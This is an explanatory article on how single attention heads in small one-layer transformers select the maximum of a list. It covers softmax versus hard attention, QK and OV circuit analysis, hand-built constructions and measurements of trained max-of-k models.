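# How transformers select a maximum with attention, and whether one head does it

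## What does it mean for attention to select a maximum?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or, in this case, numbers) and predicts an output from them. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Each head scores the tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted mix of information from those tokens. If larger numbers always get higher scores, most of the weight goes to the largest number in a list, and a head that copies what it attends to will output the maximum. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, use finding the maximum as a test case because very small models can do it. It is an open question whether training produces one head that finds the maximum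 for every input or several heads that divide the task.

### Inside a one-layer transformer

The models in most of this work have a single layer of attention and no MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that normally follow each attention layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out the standard way of analysing such "attention-only" transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They left out MLPs partly because they had been much less successful at understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

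In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The model has one head and represents everything internally as vectors of 32 numbers. Given a list such as 3, 7, 4, 7, it computes its answer as follows.

1. An embedding matrix *E* supplies one learned vector for each token, and a matrix *P* supplies another for each position. Their sum is the starting content of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which later components add their outputs.
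2. At the last position the head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix *Q* to get a query. At every position it multiplies by a matrix *K* to get a key. The score of a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the vector length.
3. The softmax function turns the four scores into four weights.
4. A matrix *V* produces a value vector at every position. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, passes the sum through an output matrix *O*, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position.
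5. An unembedding matrix *U* converts that final vector into 64 logits, one for each possible answer. The number with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

Only the last position counts, because it is the only one that can attend to the whole list. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Each number enters the model as an arbitrary label with its own vector, so nothing in this design encodes the fact that 7 is larger than 4. Training has to build the ordering into the matrices.

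### Softmax, argmax and hard attention

For scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, softmax gives position $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(s_j/\theta)}$$

where θ is a positive number called the temperature, usually set to 1. Exponentiation makes every weight positive and stretches the gaps between scores, and the division makes the weights sum to one.

The name "softmax" is slightly misleading. The function returns a list of weights that indicates where the largest score is, so it is a soft version of argmax, which returns the location of the maximum. A soft version of the maximum itself should return a value close to the largest score. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) concede in a footnote to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that "softargmax" is the proper name, but they keep "softmax" because deep-learning software uses it.

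The list 3, 7, 4, 7 illustrates the differences. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), uses it to explain hard attention, an idealised weighting that ignores everything except the highest score. The softmax row below uses the same four numbers as scores, with the temperature at 1.

| Operation | Result on 3, 7, 4, 7 | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 7 | a value |
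| Argmax | {2, 4} | the positions that hold the maximum |
| Hard attention, leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0 | weights, with ties going to the first position |
| Hard attention, averaging | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | weights, with ties sharing equally |
| Softmax | 0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484 | weights, none of them exactly zero |

Softmax approaches the averaging form of hard attention as the temperature falls towards zero, but at any positive temperature the 3 and the 4 keep some weight. The tie between the two 7s doesn't change the result, because a head that copies from either position, or from both, copies a 7.

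The head must combine any of these weightings with the value vectors to output the maximum itself. Bollig builds a head that does this exactly. Each input is a vector (*z*, 0, 1), where *z* is the number. The query matrix picks out the constant 1, and the key and value matrices both pick out *z*, so each item's score and value are both *z*. For the inputs 3, 7, 4, 7, the head outputs 7 with hard attention but about 6.89 with softmax, because the smaller numbers lower the weighted average.

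That shortfall would matter if the head had to output a quantity, but the models of Gross and colleagues choose among 64 labels. An imperfect mixture can still give the correct answer, as long as the true maximum gets the highest logit. In this practical sense, a trained head can select the maximum without reaching hard attention. The next section calculates how steeply the scores must rise for this to work.

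### The QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path

Elhage and colleagues observed that one can multiply out the matrices of a one-layer model and read it as a sum of separate paths from input to output. In the notation of Gross and colleagues, where *x* encodes the tokens of the list and the subscript *q* marks the last position, the logits are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x_qE+P_q)\,QK^{T}(xE+P)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(xE+P)\,VOU \;+\; (x_qE+P_q)\,U$$

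The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. If we ignore position, it amounts to a 64-by-64 table whose entry in row *a* and column *b* is the score that the number *b* receives when the last number in the list is *a*. The factor to the right of the softmax is the OV circuit, which determines what an attended token contributes to the output. It also amounts to a 64-by-64 table, whose entry for *b* and *c* is the amount that full attention to *b* adds to the logit for *c*. The final term is the direct path from the last token to the logits, which bypasses the head.

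The direct path cannot compare numbers because it has access only to the last one. Repeating the last of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 63, would give the right answer about 26 per cent of the time, and a model needs the attention head to do much better.

The split is useful because softmax is the only non-linear step. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once, recording the attention weights, and then holding them fixed. The logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. An analyst can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it does with the attended token, using the model's parameters alone, without running it on every list.

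Each head in a layer has its own QK and OV circuits. The heads run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs. The architecture doesn't require the heads to work together, and it allows them to do the same thing.

### The task and the hypothesis

Max-of-k is the task of outputting the largest of *k* input numbers. Versions differ in ways that affect what a result means. Gross and colleagues used four numbers drawn independently, so repeats can occur. They chose four because it was the longest list for which they could still check every possible input (64⁴, or about 16.8 million). Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used a one-head model with the same width and vocabulary size, but with ten numbers that were always distinct, which removes ties. The easier half of Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public reverse-engineering puzzle, uses the digits 0 to 9 and a single attention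 layer.

The hypothesis has two parts. In the QK circuit, the attention score should rise with the attended number, whatever the last number in the list is. In the OV circuit, attending to a number should raise that number's logit above all the others, so the largest entry in each row of the OV table should be on the diagonal. Either part can fail alone. A head might reliably attend to the 7 but raise the logit for 8 the most, or it might copy the attended number correctly but sometimes score a 4 above a 7.

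Heads readily learn to copy in other settings. Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer model trained on text and judged that 10 of its 12 heads copied to a significant degree, using a measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. They cautioned that a matrix can pass this test and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. Copying is easier to check for max-of-k, because 64 rows are few enough to inspect one by one.

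### Three meanings of "universal"

Asking whether a "universal" head finds the maximum can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that, within a single trained model, the same head selects the maximum whatever its value and wherever it appears in the list. From here on, "universal head" means a head that does this. A head that handled only numbers above 30, or only maxima in the first half of the list, would not qualify.

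Another claim is that networks trained from different random seeds might all arrive at the same mechanism. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, call this the universality hypothesis and trace it to Olah and co-authors in 2020 and, under the name "convergent learning", to Li and co-authors in 2016. Gross and colleagues trained their model from 151 different seeds to check that their proofs about its accuracy carried over from one copy to the next, and they report that all the copies behave similarly. But any internal arrangement could recur across seeds. If every seed produced two heads that split the numbers between them, the mechanism would be universal in this sense even though no model would contain a universal head.

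A head could also be universal across tasks. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models contain a small number of heads whose queries encode the condition a list item has to meet, and that this encoding carries over to other lists and tasks. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) examines whether one head can support both the minimum and the maximum, using the same scores and values with two different linear read-outs. It proves that for one head to support both on lists of *n* integers drawn from *M* possible ones, at least one of three quantities must grow roughly as the square root of min{√*M*, *n*}: the dimension of the value vectors, the bits of precision in them, or the logarithm of their permitted length. With two separate heads, about 8 ln *M* dimensions each are enough, which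 is 34 for 64 possible integers.

The theorem describes growth, and for 64 numbers the square root in question is below 3, so it appears to rule out little at the size of the toy models. It also assumes a fixed query. It would not cover a head that received a different query for each task, as filter heads do, because reversing the sign of the query reverses the order of the scores, and the same keys then give the minimum the highest score. A head can still be universal for max-of-k without being able to do anything else.

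### Three kinds of committee

The alternative to a universal head is a committee, in which several heads together determine the answer. In a partition, each head handles its own part of the vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals saw this in two-head models trained to sort lists, where the heads learned to copy separate ranges of numbers. In a redundant ensemble, each head does roughly the whole task and the model adds the results. *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this in models that decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. The heads may also perform different subtasks, none of which is enough alone. The harder half of the Bau Lab puzzle could require this, since its two-layer model receives numbers up to 99 as separate tens and ones digits. One head might find the largest tens digit while another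 compares the ones.

Every head in a redundant ensemble might be able to find the maximum unaided, which blurs the contrast with a universal head. A model may therefore contain a head that can do the whole task without its answer depending on that head alone. The usual way to distinguish the two is ablation, which means removing or replacing one head's contribution and seeing how the output changes. Ablating a head in a partition should cause errors mainly when the maximum falls in that head's range, while ablating one in a redundant ensemble may cause hardly any. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may give a token no weight simply because another head already attends to it and does the same job, so reading one head's weights is not a safe substitute for ablation.

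## How can one head pick out the largest number?

A single attention head with hand-chosen weights can solve max-of-k for lists of any fixed length. Building one shows what to look for in a trained model's weights, and how steeply the attention scores must rise with the size of the number for the answer to be reliable. The required steepness depends heavily on whether the model must output a token or a quantity.

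### A head built by hand

Bollig's head, which outputs the maximum as a quantity, needs only small changes to output a token instead. Suppose the embedding of each number from 0 to 63 contains a block of 64 slots, with a 1 in the number's own slot and 0 in the rest. Two more coordinates hold the number itself and the constant 1, and a second block of 64 slots starts with 0 in every slot. The position vectors are all zero. The head then works as follows.

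1. The query matrix picks out the constant 1 and multiplies it by a positive number β, so the query is β whatever the last number in the list is.
2. The key matrix picks out the coordinate that holds the number, so the key for a 7 is 7.
3. The score is the product of the two, which is 7β for a 7 and 8β for an 8. This makes β the score slope, the amount by which the score rises when the attended number rises by one.
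4. The value and output matrices copy each token's block of slots into the empty block at the last position, in proportion to the attention weights.
5. The unembedding matrix takes its logits from the newly filled block, so the logit for 7 is whatever has accumulated in slot 7.

The empty block keeps the direct path from affecting the logits. The residual stream at the last position still contains the last number's own embedding. If the head wrote to the same slots, that embedding would add 1 to the last number's logit, whether or not that number was the largest. Bollig leaves an empty slot for the same reason. His input vectors have the form (*z*, 0, 1), and an extra matrix writes the head's result to the middle slot.

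On the list 3, 7, 4, 7 with a slope of 1, slot 7 gets 0.967 and the model outputs 7, whereas Bollig's version with softmax gave about 6.89. This head is universal because no step depends on a number's position in the list or on which part of the range it comes from.

Every row in its QK circuit's 64-by-64 table of scores is 0, β, 2β and so on up to 63β. Because the rows are identical, the table has rank one, the lowest rank possible for a table that isn't all zeros. In Bollig's version, the product of the query and key matrices is a three-by-three matrix with one non-zero entry.

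A constant query works, but the query can also vary with the last number as long as it stays positive. The scores then rise more steeply after some last numbers than after others. Adding the same amount to every score in a row has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The rows of a trained model's score table can therefore look quite different from one another and still implement this mechanism, provided the scores rise along each row.

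### How much weight the maximum receives

Let $s^*$ be the highest score in a list of $n$ items, and suppose that every other item scores at least $g$ below it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $\exp(s^*)$ gives the weight on the top item:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *}\exp\big(-(s^*-s_j)\big)} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

The two sides are equal when all the other items score exactly $g$ below the top. If the maximum appears more than once, its copies together receive more attention than this minimum.

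To guarantee a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, we set the right-hand side equal to $1-\varepsilon$ and solve for the gap:

$$g = \ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a weight of 99 per cent, ε is 0.01, and the required gap is about 5.7 for a list of four and about 11.5 for a list of 1,000. The gap grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling a long list adds about 0.7.

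Consecutive integers differ in score by the slope, so a head needs a slope of 5.7 to put 99 per cent of its weight on the maximum of every list of four. Gross and colleagues measured a much lower slope in their trained one-head models, 1.236 on average. With that slope, the largest number must exceed the other three by at least five to guarantee that weight. It does so in about three-quarters of lists of four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 63. In the remaining quarter, the head may spread a noticeable share of its attention over smaller numbers.

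### Why a token needs less

Imagine an ideal copying OV circuit, in which every entry on the diagonal of the table equals *D* and every other entry equals a smaller number *O*. Let $W_c$ be the total weight on all copies of the number *c*. The logit for *c* and its lead over the logit for any other number *c′* are then

$$\ell_c = D\,W_c + O\,(1-W_c), \qquad \ell_c-\ell_{c'} = (D-O)\,(W_c-W_{c'})$$

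The model therefore outputs whichever number has the most total weight. The maximum only needs more attention than any other single value, even if that is less than half of the total.

If the numbers in the list are all different, as in Wu's lists, any positive slope gives the right answer in this idealised setting, however long the list is. The largest number has the highest score, and no other number has extra copies to make up the difference. The margin may be tiny, though. On ten consecutive numbers with a slope of 0.1, the maximum gets a weight of 0.151 and the runner-up gets 0.136, so a small irregularity in the OV circuit could change the answer.

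Duplicates make the task harder because the weights on copies of a smaller number add up. The worst case is a single maximum alongside *n* − 1 copies of the number just below it. The maximum still gets more weight than all the copies combined if $(n-1)e^{-\beta}$ is less than 1, so the slope must exceed ln(*n* − 1).

| Length of list | Slope that guarantees the right token | Slope that guarantees 99 per cent of the weight |
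|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 |

The two columns differ by ln 99, or about 4.6, at every length. For four numbers, Gross and colleagues' models exceed the smaller slope on average but fall far short of the larger one.

### A worked example with duplicates

With a slope of 1.236, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention weight by exp(1.236), or about 3.44. An 8 receives 3.44 times the weight of a 7, about 12 times the weight of a 6 and about 41 times the weight of a 5. These ratios and the ideal copying circuit together determine the answer for any list.

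| List | Weight on the 8s | Largest total on another number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.21 on the 7 | 8 |
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 on the three 7s | 8 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0.46 | 0.54 on the four 7s | 7 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 0.63 | 0.37 on the four 7s | 8 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 on the four 6s | 8 |

An 8 gets 3.44 times the weight of a 7, so the head correctly picks 8 over three 7s but wrongly picks 7 when there are four. Adding a second 8 restores the right answer. Four 6s don't outweigh one 8, since that would take twelve.

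The trained models depart from this idealisation in several ways. They accept only four numbers, so the longer lists in the table are hypothetical for them. The slope is also an average over all the steps from 0 to 63. If any one step were smaller than 1.1, three copies of the lower number could outweigh the higher one even in a list of four. Accuracy on random lists would hardly reveal this fault. Only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists consist of three copies of one number and one copy of the next, so a model could fail on all of them and still score above 99.99 per cent.

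The OV circuit can't be ideal either. The ideal 64-by-64 table, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, has a rank of at least 63, but a model that represents everything as vectors of 32 numbers can only produce a table of rank 32 or less. So the model's diagonal entries must differ from the rest of their rows by varying amounts, or its off-diagonal entries must vary, or both. On the list 7, 7, 7, 8, the 8 gets only about 15 per cent more attention than the three 7s combined. The model would answer 7 if attention to a 7 separated the logits for 7 and 8 by over 15 per cent more than attention to an 8 did.

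Compression can also produce answers that appear nowhere in the list. Suppose a rank-two OV circuit arranged the 64 numbers in order around a circle and gave higher logits to answers closer to the attended number. It would copy perfectly if all the attention went to one number. But if the attention were split almost evenly between a 6 and an 8, 7 would get the highest logit. A head with a compressed OV circuit may therefore need sharper attention than the condition on total weight suggests.

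### When the answer is a quantity

A model that has to output a real number has no such tolerance. If *m* is the maximum, the weighted average falls short of it by

$$m-\sum_i w_i z_i = \sum_i w_i\,(m-z_i)$$

No term in the sum on the right is negative, so any weight on smaller numbers pulls the output below the maximum. The output equals the maximum only when all the numbers are equal. With a slope of 1.236, the head outputs 7.62 for the list 5, 6, 7, 8 and 7.53 for the list 7, 7, 7, 8.

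If the inputs are known to be whole numbers, rounding to the nearest whole number corrects both answers. Rounding doesn't work for arbitrary real inputs, and a steeper slope reduces their worst-case error only slowly. The worst shortfall on a list of four real numbers is about 0.60 divided by the slope. At a slope of 1.236 it is 0.49, which occurs when the other three numbers are tied about 1.3 below the maximum. With whole numbers, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the slope rises, because every smaller number is at least one below the maximum. A fixed upward correction wouldn't remove the bias, because the shortfall depends on the list.

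Small shortfalls cause errors when a later part of the network needs an exact value. Bollig reuses his attention head in a two-layer transformer that recognises sorted lists. At each position, the head computes the largest number so far, and a small feed-forward network checks whether it equals the current number. A second attention layer then uses the head again to check whether any position failed. With hard attention the method is exact. With softmax and a slope of 1, the "largest number so far" at the end of the sorted list 3, 4, 7 is about 6.79, so the equality check fails and the transformer wrongly rejects the list.

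### Simulating hard attention with soft attention

Yang, Strobl and colleagues, in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2026), studied in general when a transformer with softmax attention can reproduce one with hard attention. Every operation in the transformer is continuous, so its outputs approach those of the version with averaging hard attention as the temperature falls to zero. But this argument doesn't show how low the temperature has to be for a given accuracy.

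Their answer depends on the score gap γ, defined so that every score below the maximum is at least γ below it. At temperature τ, the absolute differences between the hard weights and the soft weights add up to at most

$$2n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$$

a bound that Yang and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Edelman and co-authors. This is a slightly looser form of the calculation above. If the maximum has total weight *W*, the differences add up to exactly 2(1 − *W*), which is less than $2(n-1)e^{-\gamma/\tau}$.

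The bound is informative only when the gap is large compared with the temperature. For 7, 7, 7, 8 with a slope of 1.236, the true total difference is 0.93, but the bound is 2.32, which is above the maximum possible difference of 2 between any two sets of weights. With a gap of 5.7, the bound is 0.027, close to the true worst-case value of 0.02.

Lowering the temperature is equivalent to raising the slope, because softmax divides every score by τ. A head with a slope of 1.236 would need a temperature of about 0.22 to guarantee 99 per cent of the weight on every list of four. For whole transformers with averaging hard attention, Yang and colleagues prove that it is enough for 1/τ to grow in proportion to

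$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value in the vectors that enter the first layer, or 1 if that is larger. This keeps the output within any error that shrinks no faster than a power of *n*. The constant of proportionality depends exponentially on the number of layers.

Selecting a maximum from a fixed range of integers is an easy case for this theorem. The gap equals the slope at any list length, so 1/τ only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Many published hard-attention constructions for other tasks have gaps that shrink as a power of *n*, so they need much lower temperatures.

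The temperature still has to change with the input length *n*. Hahn showed in 2020 that changing one input symbol changes a soft-attention transformer's output by at most a constant times 1/*n*, provided the transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position vectors and sufficiently smooth operations at each position. A head with fixed weights can therefore imitate hard attention only up to some maximum length.

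In deeper models, a low temperature also magnifies errors from earlier layers. If those layers have introduced an error of up to ε into each score, the bound on the difference between the weights grows by 4ε/τ. When the intermediate results are true-or-false values, Yang and colleagues stop errors from accumulating by using a feed-forward network that rounds anything up to 1/4 to 0 and anything from 3/4 upwards to 1. They have no equivalent correction for general hard-attention transformers, whose values need not come from a finite set. In max-of-k with tokens, choosing the highest logit serves the same purpose as rounding, and it happens at the end of the only layer.

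Ties need more care when the head must identify a single position. To imitate hard attention that chooses the rightmost of several top scores, Yang and colleagues add a small bonus for later positions and multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the list. One of their formulas replaces the score at position *j* with

$$\hat{s}_j = 2cn\left(s_j+\frac{j}{2n}\right)$$

where the original scores have a gap of at least 1 and *c* sets the sharpness. For the scores 3, 7, 4, 7 with *c* = 3, the new scores are 75, 174, 105 and 180. The last position now leads the second by 6 and takes over 99.7 per cent of the weight. A head that reports the maximum value has no use for this step.

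### The maximum as a single instruction

Another way to show that a transformer can perform an operation is to write a program for it in a language that translates into transformer weights. RASP (Weiss et al., 2021) is one such language. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) define a restricted version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations they expect to be hard for transformers to learn. Each line of a RASP-L program translates into at most one transformer layer.

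In the original language, an attention step selects certain earlier positions and averages their values. Zhou and colleagues also let it take the largest or smallest selected value instead. One line of code can then find the maximum of a list by selecting everything so far and keeping the largest value. The program for the minimum negates the numbers, finds their maximum and negates the result.

This "max-aggregation" adds two scores at each position. The first is the position's value, between 1 and the vocabulary size |*V*|, and the second is a bonus of 2|*V*| if the position meets the selection condition. With 64 possible values, an eligible item scores at least 1 + 128 = 129 and an ineligible one at most 64, so every eligible item outranks every ineligible one. A softmax at zero temperature then puts all the weight on the largest eligible value. For max-of-k, every item is eligible, so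 the bonus is the same throughout and cancels out, leaving the values as the scores, just as in the hand-built head with a slope of 1.

The selection condition can make a head much more complicated. To sort a list, Zhou and colleagues' program repeatedly chooses the smallest number that is larger than the current one. Which numbers are eligible depends on the current number, so a constant query doesn't work. In their construction, the query and key vectors for the condition have one coordinate for every item in the vocabulary. With 64 numbers, the table for "larger than the current number" has rank 63, while finding the plain maximum needs only rank one.

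Zero temperature is a strong assumption. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights so that the softmax can saturate at any length, which they note avoids Hahn's limit. A trained model has finite weights, so it must rely on a finite slope. Zhou and colleagues use the existence of a short RASP-L program to predict which tasks transformers will learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. They don't claim that training produces weights like those of the translated program, and they leave open which mechanism the trained models use.

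## What do models with a single head learn?

Trained one-head models work much like the hand-built head. Their attention scores rise steadily with the size of the number, and the head copies nearly every number it attends to. The main evidence comes from Gross and colleagues, who measured both behaviours in 151 trained models. An informal tutorial and a preprint describe similar behaviour in models of the same size, with much less analysis.

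### The model and its training

Gross and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) removed almost everything from the transformer except attention. Their model has no MLP, no biases (constants that many networks add after a matrix multiplication) and no layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most transformers. The head's queries, keys and values are vectors of 32 numbers, the same width as the residual stream. The model has 8,320 parameters, about half of them in the head. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross called such models "in some sense the simplest transformers that you can imagine".

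The team trained each model on 384,000 random lists of four numbers, in a single pass of 3,000 batches of 128. One run takes less than an hour on an ordinary processor. They trained 151 models, each from a different random seed, and the average accuracy on all 16.8 million possible lists was 99.92 per cent. The training lists cover at most 2.3 per cent of the possible ones, so the models can't have reached this accuracy by memorising answers.

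An average accuracy of 99.92 per cent still leaves about 13,000 wrong answers. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.15 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the average and a perfect score. Since no model can score above 100 per cent, a minority of models must do noticeably worse than the rest.

### Separating numbers from positions

A score could depend on a number's embedding or on its position vector. To separate the two, Gross and colleagues took the average of the four position vectors and added it to every number's embedding on the key side. Only the deviations from that average then count as positional. On the query side they added the vector for the last position, because every query that matters comes from there. The scores, before division by √32, split into two tables:

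$$\underbrace{(E+\mathbf{P}_q)\,QK^{T}(E+\bar{\mathbf{P}})^{T}}_{\text{by number, }64\times 64}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{(E+\mathbf{P}_q)\,QK^{T}(P-\bar{\mathbf{P}})^{T}}_{\text{by position, }64\times 4}$$

Here **P**_q repeats the last position's vector in every row, and the barred **P** repeats the average vector in every row. The OV circuit splits in the same way, and the direct path gives a fifth table. The figures below are means and standard deviations over the 151 models. Scores have been divided by √32.

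| Part of the model | What Gross and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| Score by attended number | rises by 1.236 ± 0.056 per step |
| Score by position | average size 0.31 ± 0.18 |
| Logits from the attended number | its own logit is 21.68 ± 0.83 above the average of the others |
| Logits from the attended position | negligible |
| Direct path from the last number | average size 2.54 ± 0.20 |

### How the scores rise

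Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to see how close the trained score tables come to the hand-built head's rank-one table. This method rewrites any table as a sum of rank-one tables. Each of these is the product of a pattern down the rows and a pattern across the columns, and its singular value measures its size.

In the trained models, one component accounts for almost all of the score matrix. Its singular value is about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13. Its pattern down the rows, which shows how the scores depend on the last number in the list, is nearly flat. All 64 entries are close to 0.1243, and in a perfectly flat pattern of unit length they would each be 0.125. Its pattern across the columns rises with every step from 0 to 63, almost in a straight line.

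The size of the main component follows from the slope. If every row rose in a straight line by exactly 1.236 per step and averaged zero, the table would have one singular value of about 8,270. The measured value of 7,800 is close to that, so it isn't separate evidence for the mechanism. The evidence is the small second singular value and the shapes of the two patterns.

The trained scores are less regular than the hand-built ones in some respects. Gross and colleagues examined one model, from seed 123, more closely than the others. A plot of its score table has faint bands, which they interpret as a sign that the model attends to large numbers better when the list ends in some numbers than in others. In this model, the score difference between two numbers divided by the gap between them averages 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The minimum step of 1.1 for lists of four is within one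 standard deviation of that average, so some neighbouring pairs probably fall short of it.

Gross and colleagues also removed the leading components of the matrices that make up the score table and checked whether what remained had any structure. The remainder could change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, or about 0.33 after division by √32, which is too little on its own to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. When they replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values, the largest change was usually about 1.31. The actual figure is four standard deviations higher, so the remainder isn't pure noise. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because large maxima are usually further from the runner-up, so imprecision there adds less to the training loss.

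### Where copying fails

The OV circuit copies the larger numbers as the hypothesis requires. It does so for every number above a threshold that averages 6.6 across the models, with a standard deviation of 1.2. In the seed 123 model, it does so for every number from 6 upwards.

Copying is therefore unreliable for roughly the smallest seven numbers. This matters only when the maximum is that small, because otherwise the small numbers get almost no attention. All four numbers are below 7 in 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists, or about 0.014 per cent (Gross and colleagues give 0.012). Getting all of these lists wrong would hardly change a model's accuracy.

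The same rarity probably explains why the models never learn to copy small numbers well. A training set of 384,000 random lists contains about 23,000 in which 63 is the maximum, but only about 25 in which 6 is. It will probably contain none with a maximum of 1. Many lists contain a 3, but usually with a much larger number that the head attends to instead, so training does little to correct the output when the head attends to a 3.

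Lists with small maxima would account for less than a fifth of the average error even if a model got all 2,401 of them wrong. The rest must come from lists with larger maxima, most likely those in which the second-largest number is close to the maximum.

### Close runners-up

A trained OV circuit is less even than the ideal one, which could matter when two numbers are close. For seed 123, Gross and colleagues report that when the head attends fully to the maximum, the right logit usually leads its nearest rival by at least 7. They also report that the highest and lowest logits within a single row of the OV table are about 43 apart on average. In the worst case, attending to the runner-up could therefore favour a wrong answer over the right one by about 43.

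Attention reduces that risk quickly as the gap grows. A number one below the maximum gets roughly a third of the maximum's weight, which lowers the worst-case push to about 13 per unit of attention on the maximum, still more than 7. At a gap of two, the push is about 3.7, so overturning the answer would take at least two copies of the runner-up. At a gap of three, the push is about 1.1, and the three copies that fit in a list of four aren't enough.

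The worst case is evidently rare. About 6.1 per cent of lists contain a number exactly one below the maximum. Even if every mistake were on these lists, the average model would still get nearly 99 per cent of them right. The real heads therefore handle close numbers well, even though their attention is often divided.

Gross and colleagues used this account of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Wu's estimator, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces, approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which funded the project.)

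### Position and the direct path

In a universal head, the positional scores should have little effect, but they aren't quite zero. A positional score difference of 0.31 multiplies the relative attention by about 1.36, which could change the outcome in a close case. By comparison, one step up in the number multiplies it by 3.44.

To test whether this happens, Gross and colleagues set the positional scores to zero in every model. Average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, and the standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.11 points. The models are just as accurate without positional scores, and the smaller spread suggests that removing them helped some of the weaker models. This shows that the order of the list hardly matters. The models may still use the position vectors in another way, because the average position vector and the last position's vector belong to the other score table,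 which the ablation leaves unchanged.

The direct path is also small. Its average entry is 2.54, while the attended number's own logit typically leads by about 22. In seed 123, the path mostly adds a little to the logits of larger numbers, whatever the last number is. Gross and colleagues link this to larger numbers more often being the right answer. The path also has a faint tendency to favour the last number itself. Neither effect involves comparing numbers, and both contribute very little to accuracy.

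### How much the models differ

Most of the measurements vary little from seed to seed. The slope's standard deviation is under 5 per cent of its average, and the entries of the flat query pattern vary by about 0.2 per cent. The ratio between the first and second singular values varies more, at 620 ± 130, but even a ratio of 300 would mean the table is very close to rank one.

In an appendix, Gross and colleagues ranked the models by that ratio, by accuracy, and by two of their proven bounds. They then plotted the tables of the models nearest the minimum, maximum, median and several points in between. They found little variation at a glance and report no seed that produced a different mechanism. The models differ only in degree, as with the weaker models already mentioned and differences in where reliable copying begins.

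They also trained 604 more models on longer lists, including one set with a larger vocabulary. Each model handles a single length, so the results don't show what happens when a model receives a longer list than it saw in training.

| Length of list | Possible numbers | Average accuracy across 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92 ± 0.15 per cent |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90 ± 0.18 per cent |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88 ± 0.13 per cent |
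| 10 | 128 | 99.72 ± 0.31 per cent |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5 ± 1.5 per cent |

The accuracies for the longer lists are estimated from samples, because testing every list would take far too much computation. A single model with an accuracy of about 80 per cent could produce the wide spread at length 20 if the other 150 were close to the average, so the spread needn't mean that many models had low accuracy. For these larger tasks, the evidence about the mechanism is less direct than the slope and ablation results for lists of four. It comes largely from proofs that treat the score table as nearly rank one and still guarantee a substantial accuracy.

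### A tutorial model and its constant query

An informal 2023 tutorial for newcomers to interpretability describes one-head models that have the same width and vocabulary and take lists of two to six numbers. It shows a few examples in which the last position attends most to the largest number, and an OV table with a bright diagonal. It reports no accuracy and no comparison across seeds, so it adds little evidence for the mechanism beyond Gross and colleagues' measurements.

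The tutorial does, however, contain a clue about where a trained model might get a constant query. Unlike the hand-built head, a trained model has no ready-made coordinate fixed at 1 to take the query from. For a model that handled pairs of numbers, the tutorial first plots the score table from the number embeddings alone, which shows no clear pattern. When it adds the position vectors, larger numbers consistently get higher scores.

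Expanding the score shows why. If *a* is the last number and *b* is the attended number at position *j*, the score before scaling is

$$E_aQK^{T}E_b^{T}+P_qQK^{T}E_b^{T}+E_aQK^{T}P_j^{T}+P_qQK^{T}P_j^{T}$$

Only the first two terms depend on *b*, and the first is the table that showed no clear pattern. So the ordering must come mainly from the second term, which combines the last position's vector with the attended number and is the same for every *a*. In that model, the position vector served the same purpose as the constant 1.

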